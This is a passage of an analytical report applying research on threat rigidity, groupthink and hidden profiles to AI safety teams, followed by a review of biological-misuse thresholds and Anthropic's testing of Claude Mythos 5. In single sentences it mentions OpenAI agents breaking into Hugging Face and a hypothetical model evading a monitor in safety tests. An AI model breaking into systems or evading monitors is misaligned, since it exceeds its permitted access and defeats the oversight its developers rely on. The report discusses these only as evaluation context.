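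In *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), Clark Gilbert used case studies of newspapers facing the rise of digital media to distinguish resource rigidity, where a company fails to change what it invests in, from routine rigidity, where it fails to change how it uses those investments. Newspapers that saw digital media as a threat were willing to spend money on it. But the same sense of threat made their routines more rigid, and they tended to treat the website as another edition of the printed paper. Gilbert found that a separate unit for the new business could escape those routines.

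If safety teams work in the same way, a larger budget would be poor evidence that a developer is responding flexibly. After a scandal, the developer could double its safety spending and use all of it to run more of its existing tests. A team outside the usual structure might find it easier to ask whether those tests are the right ones.

A later study supported only part of Gilbert's account. *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change* (König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl, 2021) examined German book retailers and European mobile telecoms companies. According to the business school ESCP's summary, *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, fear of a loss made companies readier to change their investments only when managers felt they had a medium degree of control. Companies could also change their investments when managers saw a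 relevant gain and felt in control, which contradicts Gilbert's claim that a sense of threat is necessary.

Some of the evidence comes from technology and research, which are closer to AI developers' work than newspapers and bookselling are. Amabile and Conti surveyed staff at a large high-technology company before, during and after it cut many jobs. Support for creative work fell during the cuts and partly recovered later. That fits the theory, though losing colleagues could make creative work harder even if nobody felt threatened. *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*, by Asija and Ringov, used a quasi-natural experiment, in which circumstances outside the researchers' control take the place of random assignment. It found that the threat of losing knowledge could make firms' research and development less dynamic. AI developers often hire each other's researchers,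 so they face a similar threat.

By contrast, *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?* argues that firms threatened by a new technology are often more active and innovative than is usually assumed. A firm that responds by improving its old product may look rigid in hindsight, even though it was making a reasonable bet at the time.

The theory's popularity isn't much evidence for it either. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than four decades of research and found that studies often cite the theory without keeping to its assumptions and core arguments. The review calls for clearer accounts of which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions, and for research that follows its effects over time and across individuals, groups and organisations. Evidence that a company in a declining market is cautious doesn't show that threat rigidity made it so. A study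 would also need to show that managers felt threatened and then took in less information or centralised control.

### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to persist with a failing course of action, as the bank lenders did when they put more into struggling borrowers. *The Escalation of Commitment to a Failing Course of Action* (Brockner, 1992) reviews evidence that people do this partly because they don't want to admit that their earlier investment was wasted. Escalation can look just like threat rigidity from outside, since in both cases a company keeps doing what it did before.

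If self-justification is the cause, the people who chose the plan should defend it most strongly, and replacing them should help, as it did at the banks. Threat rigidity would also affect their successors, as long as the threat remained and they had learned the same routines. But self-justification isn't the only explanation for escalation. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) uses a meta-analysis to compare several theories of escalation and the many factors researchers had linked to it.

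Competitors can also influence escalation, according to *If they can do it, why not us?*, a study of leading information technology companies' investments in China. Companies were more likely to persist with an underperforming investment when larger competitors were very active or smaller ones were doing well, and less likely when larger ones were doing badly. If AI developers behave similarly, they might keep defending a weak testing method because everyone else uses it, until it visibly fails at a larger company.

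In a separate article from the threat-rigidity paper of the same year, Staw (1981) asked whether decisions that look like escalation in hindsight reveal a real pattern of error or simply turned out badly. The same doubt applies to safety teams. If a developer keeps using a test and later misses a danger, its persistence looks foolish, but people are unlikely to hear about the releases where the same test was good enough.

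### What to expect at an AI developer

Suppose a developer is ten weeks from releasing a model when a larger rival releases a better one. Its managers believe they can catch up if they release four weeks early. The threat comes from outside and they expect to overcome it, so these are the conditions in which the theory predicts unity and tighter control. The three theories lead to different expectations:

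| Theory | What the developer would do | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Threat rigidity: information | Consult fewer outside experts and consider fewer new hazards | It consults as widely as before a calmer release |
| Threat rigidity: control | Leave decisions about testing to fewer, more senior people | The same people decide as before, or more people do |
| Threat rigidity: familiar responses | Keep the usual tests and cut the new ones | It cuts both equally, or drops old tests to make room for new ones |
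| Prospect theory | Accept weaker evidence of safety to win back customers | It keeps the same standard and accepts the delay |
| Escalation of commitment | Keep a failing test because the managers who chose it don't want to admit a mistake | Newly appointed managers defend it just as strongly |

If the managers thought the company couldn't catch up with its rivals, or blamed their own past decisions, threat rigidity would instead predict more dissent and looser control. Greater unity would therefore count against the theory if it followed a scandal that everyone blamed on management, or if the company's staff had given up hope of catching up.

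Lack of time could explain some of the same behaviour. Suppose the team planned to spend seven weeks on standard tests and three on new hazards, but then had only six weeks in total. A proportional cut would leave 4.2 weeks for the standard tests and 1.8 for the new hazards. Spending all six weeks on standard tests would fit threat rigidity, but it could also be sensible if those tests covered the worst dangers. The theory would have little to explain if someone had compared the value of the two sets of tests before the cut and had good reasons for the choice.

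Commercial interest is another rival explanation. A company may skip a test because the delay would cost more than the company expects to lose from an accident, especially if most of the harm would fall on other people. Managers who make that calculation may understand the hazard well. Threat rigidity would be a better explanation if managers also overlooked a cheap test that would have protected the company itself, since a well-informed manager who cared only about the company's interests would want to run it.

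Outsiders could check some of these predictions by comparing system cards across many releases. For each release, they could record the number of outside testers, the share of tests that were new, the time allowed for testing and how recently a rival had launched a better model. Changes in who makes the decisions would be harder to see. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, leadership already has the final say, so to show centralisation, outsiders would need evidence that leaders had taken over choices that staff used to make.

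It might be hard to find a release made under little competitive pressure for comparison, because several large developers launch models every few months. A single decision is also weak evidence. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra despite strong competition, which contradicts the simple prediction that a company under pressure will take risks. But the company was also dealing with the aftermath of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and another incident might have threatened it more than losing customers to a rival.

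## Groupthink: the theory, the experiments and the disputed cases

Like threat rigidity, groupthink is a theory about people thinking less well under stress, but the proposed cause is their wish to agree. Irving Janis introduced it in 1971, after studying how American presidents and their advisers had made some disastrous decisions. He used the word much more narrowly than people do now, when it can describe almost any group that agreed on something and turned out to be wrong. Experiments have supported only parts of his theory.

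### Janis's model

Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set out Janis's theory as a chain of causes, in which each stage leads to the next:

| Stage | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Antecedents: cohesion | Members want to belong to the group |
| Antecedents: structural faults | Insulation from outsiders; a leader who is not impartial; no norms requiring methodical procedures; members with similar backgrounds and ideology |
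| Antecedents: a provocative situation | High stress from an external threat, with little hope of a better solution than the leader's; temporarily low self-esteem |
| Concurrence-seeking | The desire for unanimity overrides members' motivation to appraise the options realistically |
| Eight symptoms | Illusion of invulnerability; belief in the group's inherent morality; collective rationalisation; stereotypes of outsiders; self-censorship; illusion of unanimity; pressure on dissenters; self-appointed "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the group |
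| Seven defects | Incomplete survey of alternatives; incomplete survey of objectives; failure to re-examine the preferred choice; failure to re-examine rejected alternatives; poor information search; bias in processing information; no contingency plans |
| Outcome | A low probability of success |

The low self-esteem might come from recent failures, an unusually difficult decision or a choice in which every option seems immoral. Janis considered at least moderate cohesion necessary for groupthink, but not sufficient. A committee whose members don't care about belonging to it can therefore make a terrible decision without groupthink. He also warned against diagnosing groupthink unless practically all the symptoms were present, along with the antecedents and the defects.

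Suppose the head of research at an AI developer opens a release meeting by saying that the new model looks fine. A tester who has seen an odd result takes everyone's silence for agreement and says nothing. A colleague decides not to forward a worried email from an outside expert, and nobody asks what the company would do if the model turned out to be dangerous after release.

Janis identified the symptoms by comparing fiascos, such as the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up, which, according to *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), was also his source for two of the antecedents, similar ideology and stress from external threats. Including successes was sensible, but these cases can't independently test the theory because Janis used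 them to develop it.

### Cohesive groups

Janis thought cohesion was the most important antecedent of groupthink, so many experimenters started with it. Esser's review covers eleven laboratory studies, in which researchers created cohesion in very different ways. Some compared groups of friends with groups of strangers, while others told participants that their personalities were compatible or offered a reward to the best group.

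Two of these studies found that cohesion had no effect. A third, by Carrie Leana, found the opposite of what Janis predicted. Students who had worked together for 15 weeks shared more information than strangers when discussing which employee a company should lay off. Four other studies gave weak or mixed support. In one of them, groups argued least when they expected to get on well, but only if the experimenter had also told them to cooperate and keep the discussion short.

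Esser also describes a meta-analysis by Brian Mullen and colleagues that combined nine laboratory studies and found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. But it found signs that cohesion may harm decisions in large groups whose members are held together by liking each other rather than by commitment to the task or pride in the group.

Defenders of the theory can reply that the experiments never created the right kind of cohesion. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) point out in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* that friends who come to a laboratory for a discussion may not think of themselves as a group. The objection is fair, since a president's advisers have much more reason to care about their place in the group.

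Cohesion is also hard to identify in the historical cases. Bertram Raven found that many of Richard Nixon's aides disliked each other, but all badly wanted to be in the inner circle. Janis replied that Raven had looked at twelve people, and that the five who made the decisions got on. If either affection or ambition counts as cohesion, probably few important committees lack it.

### Leaders and procedures

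Experiments have given much more support to the idea that directive leadership contributes to groupthink. Matie Flowers trained some leaders to press for their own solution and others to encourage discussion. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. In a later study by Richardson, members of such groups also reported more self-censorship and more mindguarding. Leana found that groups tended to adopt a directive leader's preference when the leader stated it early, even though members privately agreed with their group's choice less than members of other groups did. At least some of them apparently went along with a decision they doubted.

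Aldag and Fuller object that this finding is partly true by definition, because a leader who promotes one solution and discourages discussion of others will get an incomplete survey of alternatives. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, add that studies of leadership style showed no harm to the group's performance. That claim is weaker than it sounds, because Flowers didn't measure the quality of the decisions. Richardson did, but Esser doesn't list decision quality among the effects of leadership. The experiments therefore show that directive leaders reduce discussion, but not how often this leads to a worse decision.

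Some evidence suggests that poor procedures matter too. When Callaway and Esser sorted groups by how cohesive members said they felt, the highly cohesive groups without a good procedure disagreed least and made the worst decisions. They had found nothing in their original analysis, so this result could be a product of trying a second method. In a follow-up, procedures made groups take longer but did not improve their decisions. In Kameda and Sugimori's separate experiment on how groups get stuck in failing plans, groups that had to reach unanimity made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority.

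### Threat and accountability

Turner and colleagues came closest to producing groupthink in a laboratory. They had 180 students work in groups of three on a problem about an assembly line held up by a slow worker. Independent judges scored the solutions from 1 to 7. Hiring extra staff, which the instructions ruled out, earned 1 point, and having the workers rotate every hour earned 7.

To create cohesion, the researchers gave some groups a shared name and asked them to list what they had in common, while other groups listed their differences. To create threat, they placed a video camera in the room and said they would use recordings of badly functioning groups in training courses. Afterwards, participants rated how tense and apprehensive they had felt.

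| Condition | Quality of solution | Threat that participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| Low threat, low cohesion | 2.32 | 2.38 |
| Low threat, high cohesion | 3.40 | 2.01 |
| High threat, low cohesion | 3.87 | 1.99 |
| High threat, high cohesion | 2.39 | 2.47 |

Cohesive groups under threat did badly, as Janis would have expected. But groups that were neither cohesive nor under threat did just as badly, and groups that were under threat but not cohesive had the best solutions. The symptoms didn't fit the theory either, since members of cohesive groups felt more comfortable raising objections.

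Participants reported the most threat in the two conditions that produced the worst solutions. Perhaps people who feel threatened think less well, whether or not their group is cohesive. However, participants gave their ratings after the task, so a frustrating discussion could have made them tense. Turner and colleagues also tested a related explanation based on arousal, but their analysis of the ratings didn't support it.

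In a further experiment with 123 students, all the groups were cohesive. The researchers played background music to some of the threatened groups and described it as distracting, although a pretest had shown that it did not affect performance. Groups with this excuse for failure made better decisions than threatened groups without one. Turner and colleagues concluded that groupthink is a collective effort to protect the group's good image, which is less necessary when members can blame something else for failure.

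Marceline Kroon and colleagues studied accountability in two experiments. In the first, participants played prison administrators dealing with a riot, and some expected to answer for the decision, either individually or as a group. These participants found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and made better, less risky decisions. In the second experiment, accountability had similar effects on groups of men but not groups of women. Kroon and colleagues thought accountability would prevent groupthink only when a group feared failure, not when it was too confident of a great success, which is an obvious possibility at a company developing a new technology.

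### Testing the theory on history

The most thorough historical study is by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, who analysed Janis's seven cases and three others in 1992. They used a standard set of statements to describe how each group had worked, according to books and articles about it, and compared the descriptions with an ideal pattern of groupthink. They agreed with Janis about all seven. They also classed Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Hitler as groupthink, but not two American rescue operations that Janis had suspected of it.

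Structural and procedural faults strongly predicted concurrence-seeking in this study, while cohesion and a provocative situation did not. This agrees with the laboratory results, although ten cases are very few for estimating a chain of causes. The people who wrote the source books also knew how each decision had turned out, and some may have read Janis.

Clark McCauley re-examined eight decisions, six with groupthink and two without. All eight groups were cohesive and under external threat, so neither factor could distinguish good decisions from bad ones. Aldag and Fuller counted the other six antecedents on McCauley's list and found them in 21 of 36 possible instances in the groupthink decisions (58%) and 5 of 12 in the others (42%). Without Watergate, the first figure falls to 15 of 30 (50%).

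McCauley's best predictors of groupthink were insulation, leaders who promoted their own view, and similarity among members. Similarity would matter for AI safety staff, many of whom may share a background, but none of the laboratory studies that Esser reviewed tested its effect.

The last step in Janis's theory, from defective decision-making to bad outcomes, has reasonable support. Janis and two colleagues scored 19 international crises and found that decisions with more of the seven defects had worse results for the United States. But this doesn't show that groupthink caused the defects, because a group can also fail to consider alternatives when it is short of time, badly informed or lazy.

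Methodical procedures may protect a group from groupthink even when most of the other antecedents are present. Christopher Neck and Gregory Moorhead concluded that such procedures were why the jury in the drug-trafficking trial of the carmaker John DeLorean avoided it.

### What is left of the theory

Aldag and Fuller found no study that had tested the whole model, and none whose results fully supported it. They also criticised starting with a fiasco and then looking for groupthink, because people who know that a decision failed tend to assume that the process was bad. If half of all successful committees also show self-censorship, finding it in a failed one is weak evidence that it caused the failure.

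Turner and Pratkanis distinguish three readings of the theory. On the strict reading, groupthink occurs only when every antecedent is present. On the additive reading, it gets worse with each antecedent. They found no published evidence for either. They prefer a third reading, that the effects depend on the particular combination of antecedents. This fits the results better but makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any result could be attributed to the combination.

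In *So Right It's Wrong* (2005), Robert Baron argues instead that the symptoms Janis described are real and very common, and occur in many groups without the conditions Janis thought necessary. If so, groupthink would be a poor explanation of why a particular team failed, because successful teams would often have the same symptoms.

A larger test by Won-Woo Park in 2000 also gave the theory little support. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, reports that only two of the 23 predictions Park tested were significantly supported, while seven results were significantly the reverse of what Janis predicted. At the usual 5% level, about one of 23 independent tests would be significant by chance alone, so two successes are weak evidence. Park considered the theory partially correct. Aldag, who has criticised it for three decades, thinks people keep it because it makes a good story.

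Esser is more sympathetic and thinks it is too early to decide. In earlier work he argued that groupthink can be treated as a syndrome, which a group may have without showing every symptom. That approach is reasonable in medicine, where doctors can often check a diagnosis by other means, but nobody has an independent test for groupthink.

### Group polarisation

Two related effects have much better experimental support and don't depend on Janis's full causal chain. One is group polarisation, in which people who already lean one way lean further that way after a group discussion. James Stoner, then a student at MIT, found in 1961 that groups recommended riskier choices than their members had recommended individually. Other researchers later found that groups that started out cautious often became more cautious.

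Psychologists usually give two explanations. In a group that leans towards a conclusion, members hear more arguments for it than against it, including some they hadn't thought of. Members also compare themselves with one another and may adopt a stronger position to stay in line with what the group seems to value.

Polarisation is sometimes justified. Suppose five members of a safety team start out thinking a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each then does a separate test whose result is twice as likely if the model is safe, so each becomes 67% confident that it is. If the five tests are independent, the team should be 97% confident after pooling the results. But if all five had read the same test report, they should still be only 67% confident after the meeting. A team that loses track of where its evidence came from can easily confuse these two situations.

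Glen Whyte combined polarisation with prospect theory to explain the fiascos that Janis attributed to groupthink. If most members of a group prefer a gamble to a certain loss, discussion could strengthen that preference even if no one suppresses doubts.

### Information that only one person holds

A group can also go wrong because its members spend their time discussing what they all already know. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", in which the evidence that everyone shares points to the wrong answer. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each person has two reasons to convict and one to acquit, but together they have two to convict and three to acquit.

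Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the first such experiment in 1985. Groups of four students chose between three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the best candidate's strengths among the members, only about a quarter did. The members could have identified the best candidate by sharing everything they had read, but mostly they didn't.

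In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. Groups mentioned more shared than unshared information, by about two standard deviations. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites their other main result, that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information. The effect is large whether this is a ratio of odds, as is common in such reviews, or of probabilities. If groups with full information succeeded 80% of the time, groups with a hidden profile would succeed 33% of the time under the first reading and 10% under the second.

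Laboratory tasks exaggerate the problem somewhat, because researchers arrange the evidence so that the shared part misleads. In ordinary work, the evidence that everyone has will often point the right way. But professionals also favour shared information. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* (2009) describes a study in which trained decision-makers spent more time on shared information and made less accurate diagnoses as a result.

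Having a common goal doesn't solve the problem. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* gave participants the same preferences and paid them for good decisions, yet groups chose the worse option most of the time. Knowing each other may help, which is nearly the opposite of the worry that friendly teams are dangerous. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. Strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included familiar people did best when each member had clues that the others lacked.

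A group's understanding of its task can also affect whether it finds the right answer. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, groups that believed they had enough evidence to solve a murder mystery were more likely to solve it than groups that believed they could only make a judgement. Release decisions at AI developers often look more like judgements than problems with a definite solution.

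Even sharing all the evidence may not help if people have already formed a preference. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people part of the evidence about job applicants and then a record of a discussion that contained all of it. Hardly anyone found the best applicant, although there was no group to pressure them. They had apparently formed a preference from the partial evidence and let it influence how they judged everything else. Putting every test result in a shared document therefore does not guarantee that a safety team will weigh the results fairly.

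Groups of AI agents can also fail to combine information that is spread among them. In *HiddenBench* (2025), groups of agents based on GPT-4.1 failed in this way even when researchers varied the instructions. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is mainly a reason to test newer agents before relying on them to pool evidence.

### Challenger: one bad meeting or five years of small steps

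On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints, allowing hot gas to escape. NASA managers objected strongly. Thiokol's managers then met privately and withdrew the advice. A seal failed after launch, and all seven crew members died.

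James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer searched the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident for statements about any element of groupthink. They found 88, of which roughly 59 were evidence that an element was present and roughly 29 that it was absent. The proportion that were evidence of groupthink rose during the 24 hours before the launch and then stayed high.

This is more careful than simply telling the story, but it is still weak evidence. Esser and Lindoerfer did not compare the launch with a successful one, where the ratio might have been similar. Aldag and Fuller add that any group's views converge as it approaches a decision, so the rise in the last day could be ordinary agreement. Also, because the commission was investigating a disaster, it wrote more about what people did wrong than about what they did right.

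Analysts who used the same report disagreed about which elements of groupthink were present. Moorhead and colleagues found all eight symptoms. In a later study, Esser found five, which didn't include the illusion of invulnerability he and Lindoerfer had identified in 1989. According to Turner and colleagues, the 88 statements also contained little evidence of cohesion in the sense of mutual attraction, so by Janis's rule the case would hardly count as groupthink.

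The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives a rival account, which she calls the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argues that people gradually come to accept as normal something their own standards once treated as a warning. Engineers first saw damage to an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They hadn't expected any, so they investigated, concluded that the joint had enough safety margin, and carried on. When more damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted. They mostly followed NASA's rules, and each decision looked reasonable at the time.

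On this account, the decisive errors happened long before the final meeting. By January 1986, people were used to damaged O-rings, and the engineers who objected had to show that this launch was different. They argued openly, which doesn't fit a picture of general self-censorship, although Thiokol's managers eventually overruled them.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since years of habit and pressure in the final meeting could both have contributed to the decision. Vaughan's account better explains why the engineers had such a hard case to make and why competent people who followed the rules had let the problem grow. Its own weakness is that investigators who know a disaster happened can nearly always find earlier warnings that people had learned to live with, even though many accepted deviations never lead to an accident.

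The commission's findings also suggest two simpler explanations. First, the engineers had compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage. Damage had occurred on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above. A rule requiring people to include undamaged flights would have made the danger much clearer. Second, the senior officials who approved the launch didn't know that Thiokol had initially advised against it. People lower down did know, and telling the officials might have changed their minds.

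A safety team at an AI developer could drift in the way Vaughan describes. Suppose a company accepts that its model evades a monitor in 1% of tests, and approves each new version as long as the rate is no more than 30% higher than the previous version's. After five releases, the rate could reach 3.7%, which the company might never have accepted in one step. Comparing every version with a fixed limit would prevent this. OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological uplift works similarly.

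### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate, written in about three weeks, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found neither weapons stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme.

The Senate intelligence committee's 2004 report blamed much of the prewar intelligence failure on Iraq on groupthink. It described a "collective presumption" that Iraq had active weapons programmes, which led analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as proof and dismiss contrary evidence. The signs of groupthink it listed included considering few alternatives, gathering information selectively and pressuring people to conform. The committee also found that the agencies hadn't used their existing formal methods for challenging assumptions.

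The committee identified another error, which it called layering, in which analysts built new judgements on earlier ones without carrying over the uncertainty. If a conclusion depends on three independent judgements, each with an 80% chance of being right, all three will be right only about half the time. An analyst who treats the first two as facts will still feel 80% sure of the conclusion. The same error could occur in a threat model with several steps, especially if a different specialist estimates each one.

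A presidential commission chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It blamed a lack of good intelligence, poor analysis and a failure to tell readers how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. Much of the case for biological weapons came from a single Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom American officials had not interviewed before the estimate. Some people at the CIA seriously doubted him, but their doubts didn't reach the policymakers who relied on his claims.

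The commission found no evidence that politicians had made analysts change their conclusions, though it thought the climate of the time had discouraged scepticism. This climate is perhaps the best argument for a social explanation, since analysts who expected a war may have seen little point in questioning what nearly everyone believed.

But much of Janis's theory doesn't fit the case. Janis described small, close-knit groups, whereas several large agencies with different interests wrote the estimate. It also recorded open disagreement. Experts at the Department of Energy thought that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for rockets, while the CIA believed they were for enriching uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006)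 that the investigators had misused the term "groupthink" for this reason.

Jervis also thought the analysts' main conclusion was plausible given what they knew, though they should have been much less certain of it. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and deceived inspectors in the 1990s, and several foreign intelligence services believed it still had weapons. An analyst working alone, with no wish to please colleagues, could have reached the same conclusion.

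In this case, "groupthink" mostly labels the error without explaining it, because a "collective presumption" is just a belief that many people shared. To explain the error, investigators would have to show that the wish to agree kept people from noticing or reporting their doubts. The evidence that procedures went unused and that doubts didn't reach decision-makers is more specific, and it is useful even without Janis's theory.

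### What would be worth checking in a safety team

The research gives little reason to worry about a safety team merely because its members like each other or share a goal. Friendship may become a problem in a large team that has little else holding it together, but colleagues who know each other can also be better at pooling information. Checking how the team makes particular decisions would be more useful.

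An investigator could start by finding out who speaks first, because a team may hear fewer facts and consider fewer options if a manager who wants to release a model gives an opinion before the testers do. Public documents rarely show the order in which people spoke. For example, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's leaders state their preference before the Safety Advisory Group gives its recommendation.

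Written procedures are easier to check, as long as the investigator looks at whether staff follow them. The record of a decision should show which alternatives the team considered, whether it reconsidered any it had rejected, and whether it reviewed all the test results. It should also show whether the team compared the model with the original threshold or only with the previous model.

The investigator could look for unshared information by asking each tester privately what they knew before the meeting, then comparing the answers with what reached the decision-maker. Suppose 20 relevant findings were each known to only one tester, and the decision-maker heard four of them. That would be a serious weakness even if everyone had been frank and the decision happened to be right.

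A questionnaire about groupthink would be less useful. Richardson used a commercial one with five questions for each of the eight symptoms. Esser reports that the consistency of people's answers within each set ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, where 1 would be perfect, so the questionnaire could hardly distinguish one symptom from another.

Private ratings of a model's danger, written before the testers meet, would be more informative because an investigator could compare them with the decision. Suppose four of seven testers privately rated a model as High, but the minutes record unanimous agreement that it was below High. The four may have heard a good argument or given in to pressure. Asking them again in private after the meeting would help to show which, because those who had only given in would probably still rate the model as High. If all seven had rated it below High before the meeting, pressure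 in the meeting couldn't explain their agreement, and the investigator should look at the evidence they had seen and their prior assumptions.

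## Biological misuse: how the assumed attacker shapes the evaluation

In biology, the assumption that most affects a safety team's conclusions is who the attacker would be. If the team worries about novices, it tests whether a model helps people with little training do something that biologists already know how to do. If it worries about skilled groups, it recruits people with doctorates and tests whether the model helps them do something that hardly anyone could do before. The same model can look alarming in one test and harmless in the other, and a safeguard that stops a student may do little against a government laboratory.

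### Two attackers and four thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic each have one threshold for weak attackers and another for strong ones. Anthropic calls its thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, after chemical and biological weapons.

| Threshold | Assumed attacker | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Give meaningful help towards a known threat |
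| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significantly help them make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Let the expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do the full engineering or synthesis work by itself |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Replace the rare specialist the team would otherwise need to develop and use a new weapon |

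Anthropic's footnotes describe the attacker in CB-2 fairly concretely. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from top international programmes, but it lacks specialists of whom there are perhaps only a few hundred. The weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to or worse than COVID-19. Anthropic's baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, while OpenAI's baseline for its High threshold is 2021.

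The two lower thresholds are similar enough that a model near one is probably near the other. The upper two differ more. A model that gave an expert the one idea they were missing could arguably meet OpenAI's definition, but it would meet Anthropic's only if a team could use it to complete the entire process, from design to deployment, without the specialist.

Most other developers that describe a biological attacker start with a weak one. Zhang quotes Amazon on "a non-subject matter expert" and G42, an Emirati company, on someone with only introductory biology experience. Google DeepMind refers to actors with low to medium resources. Meta covers both small cells with low or moderate skill and well-resourced groups of highly skilled people.

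Novices are more numerous and have more to learn from a model, but a team that considers only them can miss much of the added risk, as the earlier example with invented numbers showed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the evidence, makes a similar point about states, which may gain less in relative terms but have the staff and equipment to use whatever they gain. Chan et al. expect lone actors to get information and troubleshooting help from AI but still struggle with the physical work. Insiders pose a separate problem because they can get round the checks that a model's safeguards depend on. Chan et al. therefore want developers to report uplift separately for each type of user.

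### How Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card for two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, has safeguards that restrict its help with biology. Claude Mythos 5 shows what the model can do without them, and Anthropic planned to give only vetted users access to its biology capabilities. The human trials had few participants, and nearly all of them were highly trained.

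| Trial | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a catastrophic biological attack on paper | Five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models | Teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps |
| Planning with a new chemical agent | Seven PhD chemists with the model, three with only the internet | Moderate uplift overall |
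| Protecting a crop from an engineered disease | Six PhD biologists, each paired with a language-model expert | Two of the three generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams |

Anthropic describes some of these participants as non-experts, meaning only that they worked outside their speciality. The attacker in CB-1 has just a basic technical background and no PhD scientist working alongside them, and none of the trials gave the model to such people. For that threshold, Anthropic relied on automated tests, the opinions of expert testers and its experience with earlier models. It would have assumed that Mythos 5 had CB-1 abilities unless it found compelling evidence to the contrary.

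The automated results were strong but uneven. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on virology questions on which experts averaged 0.221. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two longer planning tasks, where Anthropic considered anything above 0.80 notable. The 0.77 was slightly worse than the scores of two earlier models, apparently because Mythos 5 gave shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned marks. A safety team that relied on this task alone might have concluded that Mythos 5 was less dangerous than those models.

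CB-2 was a much closer decision. The crop exercise was the strongest piece of evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. Independent graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. Anthropic took the generalists' success as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. All six teams used the model, so the exercise can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. Also, the task was to defend a crop, which may need different skills from making a weapon.

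Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, mainly because the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new and its strategic judgement was poor. For example, it sometimes noticed a flaw in a plan and carried on with the plan anyway. Anthropic had no way of checking before release whether the model's biological designs would work in a laboratory. It acknowledged that the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially increase the team's chance of developing a new weapon. It judged the overall risk low, though higher than for any of its previous models.

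These two findings are compatible only because of how Anthropic now defines CB-2. Anthropic revised the threshold on 26 May, shortly before publishing the card. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the system card for an earlier model, gives the previous wording, which covered any model that could "significantly help" actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. A model that materially increases a strong team's chances would seem to fit that description. But the old threshold also required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, whereas comparable damage is now enough. The revision made the threshold harder to reach in terms of the help a model gives but easier in terms of potential damage, and Mythos 5 might have fallen short of the old version too. Anthropic called the change a clarification of what it had always meant, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*.

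In September, Anthropic again judged that the next version, Mythos 5.1, had CB-1 abilities and fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by outside reviewers who used only public evidence, agreed that the model probably hadn't crossed CB-2. But the reviewers objected that the decision might rest on fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. They were more concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had let outsiders test a version of the model for other dangers.

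### The "cannot rule out" rule

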